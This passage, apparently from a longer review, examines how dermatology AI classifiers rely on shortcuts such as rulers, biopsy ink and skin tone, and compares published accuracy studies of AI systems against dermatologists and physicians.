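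Attia and Mukherjee tested the result by changing the skin tone around 150 lesions. The ordinary network changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases and the retrained one in 5.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images went from 84.8% to 83.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 real images of darker skin, accuracy rose slightly, from 64% to 66%. Random backgrounds worked about as well as realistic skin tones, so the benefit seems to come from the background no longer predicting the diagnosis. The retraining might well reduce the effect of rulers too, since the repainting would cover many of them, but Attia and Mukherjee did not compare the same lesions with and without a ruler.

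Such a comparison would not be hard to set up. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of how to remove these biases from melanoma classifiers, includes test sets of the same dermoscopic images from Heidelberg University with and without digitally added rulers.

All of these tests begin with an artefact that somebody already suspects. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2025) instead looked for any image features that affected a classifier's answer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington used a generative model to produce counterfactuals, which are images altered until the classifier gives a different answer, and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed. They found that the five classifiers they examined used pigmentation patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the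 colour balance of the photograph, which a doctor can't move out of the frame as they could a ruler.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts in large multimodal models, a newer kind of system that takes text and images together and answers in words. A user can show such a model an image of a lesion and ask whether the lesion is malignant. Their method tests tens of thousands of words as possible visual concepts. For each word, it finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then calculates whether a small step in that direction would make the answer "malignant" more likely.

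Unlike the Stanford observation, this method can distinguish a feature that influences the model from one that merely correlates with its answers. The researchers tested it with simple shapes and colours, using models whose true dependence on each feature they could measure. When a misleading feature had the opposite correlation in the audit images from the one in training, the method got the direction of its effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations. It failed for features defined by their position in the image, where saliency maps work better.

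In OpenFlamingo, a small open model, two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). But the images that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. To test whether such ink affected the model, Janizek and colleagues added purple and blue dots to computer-generated pictures of skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" for both light and dark skin. When the prompt also included example images with their diagnoses, the dots had this effect only on dark skin.

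A shortcut in such a model can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the training data, so the result of a test with one prompt may not hold for another. The main experiments added ink and changed the body part shown, but did not add rulers. The ink test used plain generated skin, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many real lesions the model would misjudge. The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not provide.

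## How claims that AI matches dermatologists have been tested since

In 2018, Seung Seog Han, a dermatologist in Seoul, and his colleagues put a classifier for photographs of skin tumours online as a web application, which let other people try it on their own photographs even though they couldn't see inside it. Two letters about the classifier prompted the Stanford commentary that mentions rulers.

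### The dispute over Han's classifier

Du‐Harpur and colleagues describe the classifier as a ResNet-152, a CNN designed at Microsoft, which Han's group trained on nearly 20,000 images from various sources. Its reported AUC was 0.91. Cristian Navarrete-Dechent, a dermatologist in Chile, and his colleagues then tested it on 100 lesions from the ISIC archive that it had not been trained on, and it diagnosed only 29 correctly. Their letter, *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?*, also reported that the melanoma score for one photograph rose from 12% to 40.5% when they flipped the image.

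Mirroring a photograph doesn't make the mole in it more dangerous, so the score must have depended on something besides the disease. One photograph can't show how often this happens, but later researchers looked for the same weakness in other models. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examined melanoma classifiers that matched or outperformed dermatologists on ordinary tests. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* reported that rotating a photograph, or using another photograph of the same lesion, led to wrong diagnoses for up to 22% of images.

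A network can rank cancers above benign lesions quite well and still often name the wrong disease, so the 29 correct diagnoses do not necessarily imply an AUC far below 0.91, as Du‐Harpur and colleagues take them to. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant*, report that a newer algorithm from Han's group had an average AUC of 0.939 across ten diseases in 1,300 images from Edinburgh, yet its first choice from 178 possible diseases was right only 53% of the time. A score of 29% is still poor, but it does not mean that accuracy fell from 91% to 29%.

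Han's group published the other letter, *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2018), about how to interpret the scores such a network produces. A melanoma score of 40.5% does not necessarily mean a 40.5% chance of melanoma, because training does not guarantee that scores match real frequencies. Flipping the photograph would change a clinic's decision only if the score crossed the clinic's threshold. This is a fair reason not to take the scores literally, but it does not explain why a flip should change them so much.

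By 2020, Han's group had accepted much of the general criticism. Their paper lists reasons why a classifier may perform worse in practice than in published studies, including training on too few diseases or on unusual cases from hospital archives, and basing predictions on misleading features of the image.

### Tracing the influence of the ruler remark

In that 2020 paper, Han and colleagues also cite the Stanford commentary where they argue that a classifier trained on only a few diseases may start from a false assumption about what the lesion could be. They don't cite it for rulers. When they warn about misleading features, they cite a study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays. For the effects of image composition and skin markings, they cite Navarrete-Dechent's letter and the ink experiment by Winkler's group.

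Reporting guidelines now cover information that would help someone find a ruler problem. In December 2021, 19 members of an ISIC working group published the CLEAR Derm guidelines, *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues). dermsquared's *Recommendations Developed for Dermatology Artificial Intelligence* lists image artefacts among the checklist's data items, along with image types and technical details of how the pictures were taken. According to The Hospitalist, the details for photographs include the type of camera, whether conditions were standardised, and whether a professional or a layperson took the picture.

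The ruler remark may have contributed to the checklist's item on artefacts, and there are personal links between the two. Roxana Daneshjou, the checklist's first author, worked at Stanford, and Han was a co-author. Novoa and Ko, who co-wrote the commentary, later joined Daneshjou in writing *Best practices for clinical skin image acquisition in translational artificial intelligence research* (Phung, Muralidharan and colleagues). These links do not show that rulers were the reason for the item. Other groups had already published the experiments with ink and scale bars and the hand-labelled survey of ISIC artefacts when the checklist appeared, so the working group had good reason to ask about artefacts even without the Stanford remark.

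Other researchers have taken up the checklist. A 2023 review, *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses*, assessed study quality with a tool it describes as in line with CLEAR Derm. Any effect on regulation is less clear. Daneshjou told The Hospitalist that she hoped the guidelines would help regulators assess algorithms, but this does not show that any regulator has adopted them. Henkel, Bamarni and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Dermatology*, summarise the European Union's AI Act as requiring risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after a product goes on sale. Those requirements could cover a ruler shortcut, but they apply to high-risk AI in general and are not evidence that dermatology influenced the Act.

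Two other changes since 2018 had strong causes apart from the ruler problem. Navarrete-Dechent's test was already a reason to try classifiers on outside images, whatever caused their failures. The push for more images of dark skin came from evidence of unequal performance, which can occur even when a dataset has no rulers. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary Research on Progress in Skin Cancer Prevention*, a 2025 review, notes that models trained mainly on light skin misclassify more lesions on darker skin.

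The ruler remark seems to have mattered most as an example that people remember and repeat. The ink experiments and the tests in which classifiers failed on outside images probably did more to change how researchers work, because they produced measurements that others could cite.

### Comparisons with doctors since 2020

Han and colleagues compared their newer algorithm both with doctors who saw only photographs and with doctors who had examined the patient. They trained it on images from another hospital and from websites, then ran it without modification on 10,426 biopsied lesions from Severance Hospital in Seoul, of which 1,222 were malignant. For each lesion, one of 65 attending physicians had recorded a diagnosis before the biopsy, knowing the patient's history. In a separate test, 44 dermatologists each diagnosed 30 of the cases from photographs alone.

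Navarrete-Dechent returned to the subject as last author of *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024). The review found 53 comparisons published up to August 2022. It pooled the results of the 19 that used only dermoscopic images, asked a two-way question such as benign or malignant, and reported enough data.

A prospective study collects its cases after it is planned, instead of taking them from an archive. For *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), Heinlein, Maron and colleagues gathered 1,910 lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals suspected of being melanoma. They tested All Data Are Ext (ADAE), an open-source system that averages the outputs of 90 networks, all trained on public ISIC images. Doctors took six dermoscopic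 images of each lesion from different angles, and the researchers averaged the results. They used one hospital's lesions to set the system's threshold and compared its diagnoses with the doctors' on the other 1,571. The doctors diagnosed patients in person, though not all had finished their specialist training.

| Comparison | What the doctors had | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Doctors' sensitivity | Doctors' specificity |
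|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 44 dermatologists | Photographs | 66.9% | 87.4% | 65.8% | 85.7% |
| Han and colleagues, 65 physicians | The patient | 62.7% | 90.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% |
| Salinas and colleagues, all clinicians | Mainly images | 87.0% | 77.1% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Salinas and colleagues, expert dermatologists | Mainly images | 86.3% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 74.4% |
| Heinlein and colleagues | The patient | 92.2% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

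The rows use different lesions and thresholds, so the AI can be compared only with the doctors in the same row. When both had only photographs, Han's algorithm did about as well as the dermatologists, but physicians who had seen the patients did better than the algorithm on both measures. The physicians' lead over the algorithm was wider when the task was to name the exact disease. On the 1,320 cases in the photograph test, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 68.1% of the time, against 49.5% for the algorithm and 37.7% for the dermatologists. The two groups of doctors were different people, and the physicians had slightly more experience, but most of the 30-point gap between the groups probably came from seeing the patients.

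Salinas and colleagues describe the performance of AI and expert dermatologists as clinically comparable. Against generalists, the AI had much higher sensitivity (92.5% against 64.6%) but lower specificity (66.5% against 72.8%). Most of the 31 dermoscopy studies in the wider review tested their AI on held-back images from the same collection as the training images, and an AI that uses rulers as a shortcut can pass that kind of test.

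In the German study, ADAE detected 602 of 653 melanomas and the doctors detected 479, but ADAE also raised 300 false alarms, compared with 158 for the doctors. It therefore found 123 more melanomas and raised 142 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a clinic would use ADAE's results. Surgeons removed every lesion in the study, including the 174 melanomas that the doctors had diagnosed as something else. If the hospitals had removed only the lesions that ADAE called melanoma, they would have left in place 618 lesions that were harmless or less dangerous than melanoma, along with 51 melanomas.

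Heinlein and colleagues say that ADAE outperformed the doctors on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 0.798 to 0.781. Their p-value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵, seems to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same lesions, and a test of that kind can make almost any difference look too large to be due to chance. The confidence intervals, 0.779 to 0.814 for ADAE and 0.760 to 0.802 for the doctors, overlap and better show how close the result was.

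The largest recent comparison appeared in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) reports that Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues in Lyon tested three AI systems against 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. Each case combined clinical and dermoscopic images with the patient's history, and the researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. The main task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

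| Reader or system | Accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| Dermatologists with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a foundation model, meaning that its developers trained it on a broad range of data before adapting it to particular tasks. The image-only version matched clinicians with three to ten years' experience, and the most experienced doctors were only two points ahead. When classifying cases as benign or malignant, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the doctors. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%, and the most experienced doctors missed fewer cancers than the model. The term "real-world" in the headline also overstates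 how realistic the test was, because the physicians worked from prepared cases and did not examine anybody.

### Which designs could expose a ruler shortcut

None of these comparisons changed only the ruler in an image, as the scale-bar experiment had changed only the scale bar. They could therefore reveal a model's reliance on rulers only indirectly, through a drop in accuracy at hospitals that use rulers differently.

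Han's study came closest to having the images needed to test whether rulers mislead the algorithm. A surgical ruler or a marker sometimes showed which lesion the doctors had biopsied, and about 88% of the lesions were benign. If the algorithm had treated rulers as a sign of cancer, it would have misclassified some of these benign lesions as malignant. But Han and colleagues do not give separate results for images with rulers, so the number of such errors, if any, can't be determined from the overall specificity. Someone with access to the images could still count them or, better, remove the rulers digitally and run the algorithm again.

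The German study was less likely to expose the problem, because Heinlein and colleagues told the doctors to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings. This was a sensible precaution and a rare case of concern about artefacts visibly changing how researchers collected images. However, the results are little guide to how ADAE would perform in a clinic that leaves markings in the frame. Specificity still varied widely between hospitals, from 33% at one to 80% at another. The lower figure is based on only 27 lesions that were not melanoma, and differences in patients or cameras could explain the variation as easily as any remaining artefacts.

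In the Lyon comparison, PanDerm did worse when given more information. McNulty quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the clinical photographs in the test were taken from farther away and showed more complex scenes than the close-ups used in training. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the overall result. A ruler shortcut could similarly lower accuracy and leave researchers with several possible causes.

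A meta-analysis does not correct for shortcuts that inflated accuracy in the original tests if most of those tests used images from the same sources as the training data. The rotation tests by Young and colleagues can detect unstable scores, but they could miss reliance on rulers, because the network could respond just as strongly to a ruler after the image is rotated.

### Accuracy on images and value in a clinic

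Even so, the outside tests suggest that these classifiers probably don't depend mainly on quirks of their training collections. ADAE's AUC was 0.951 on the ISIC test set and 0.916 at the seven German hospitals, where every lesion was suspicious enough to remove. The newer Han algorithm's AUC was 0.896 on 386 cases at its home hospital and 0.863 on 10,426 cases from Severance. If either network had relied mostly on one hospital's rulers, lighting or framing, its AUC should have fallen much more. Both systems are newer than the 2017 Stanford network, though, so their results don't establish how that network would have performed.

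The stronger objection is that accuracy on images is a poor measure of what a classifier would add in a clinic. Han's two comparisons support this, since the same algorithm matched dermatologists working from photographs but did worse than physicians who examined patients. Du‐Harpur and colleagues note that expert readers had a sensitivity of 81.2% in a large online test, whereas a Cochrane review of clinical studies put dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma with dermoscopy at 92%. They suggest that image archives contain unrepresentative lesions, which would make doctors look worse than they are. In the German study, however, the doctors did examine the patients, and ADAE still found more melanomas. But that study included only lesions that a doctor had already judged suspicious, so it could not test whether AI would find the ones that doctors overlook.

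Doctors also choose a classifier's input when they decide which lesions to photograph and how to frame them. Han and colleagues point out that a classifier may do worse without this help, and they limit their own conclusions because their images were good hospital photographs. Han and Navarrete-Dechent, who had disagreed in 2018, later worked with colleagues on *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (2022), which reports that a leading classifier did worse when patients used it for internet searches.

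Henkel and colleagues similarly distinguish between systems for doctors and apps for the public. They cite a first prospective study in which AI support improved both the sensitivity and specificity of melanoma diagnosis. This is closer to how a clinic would use a classifier than a comparison of AI against dermatologists. They describe the available evidence for apps aimed at patients as "very unsatisfactory overall".
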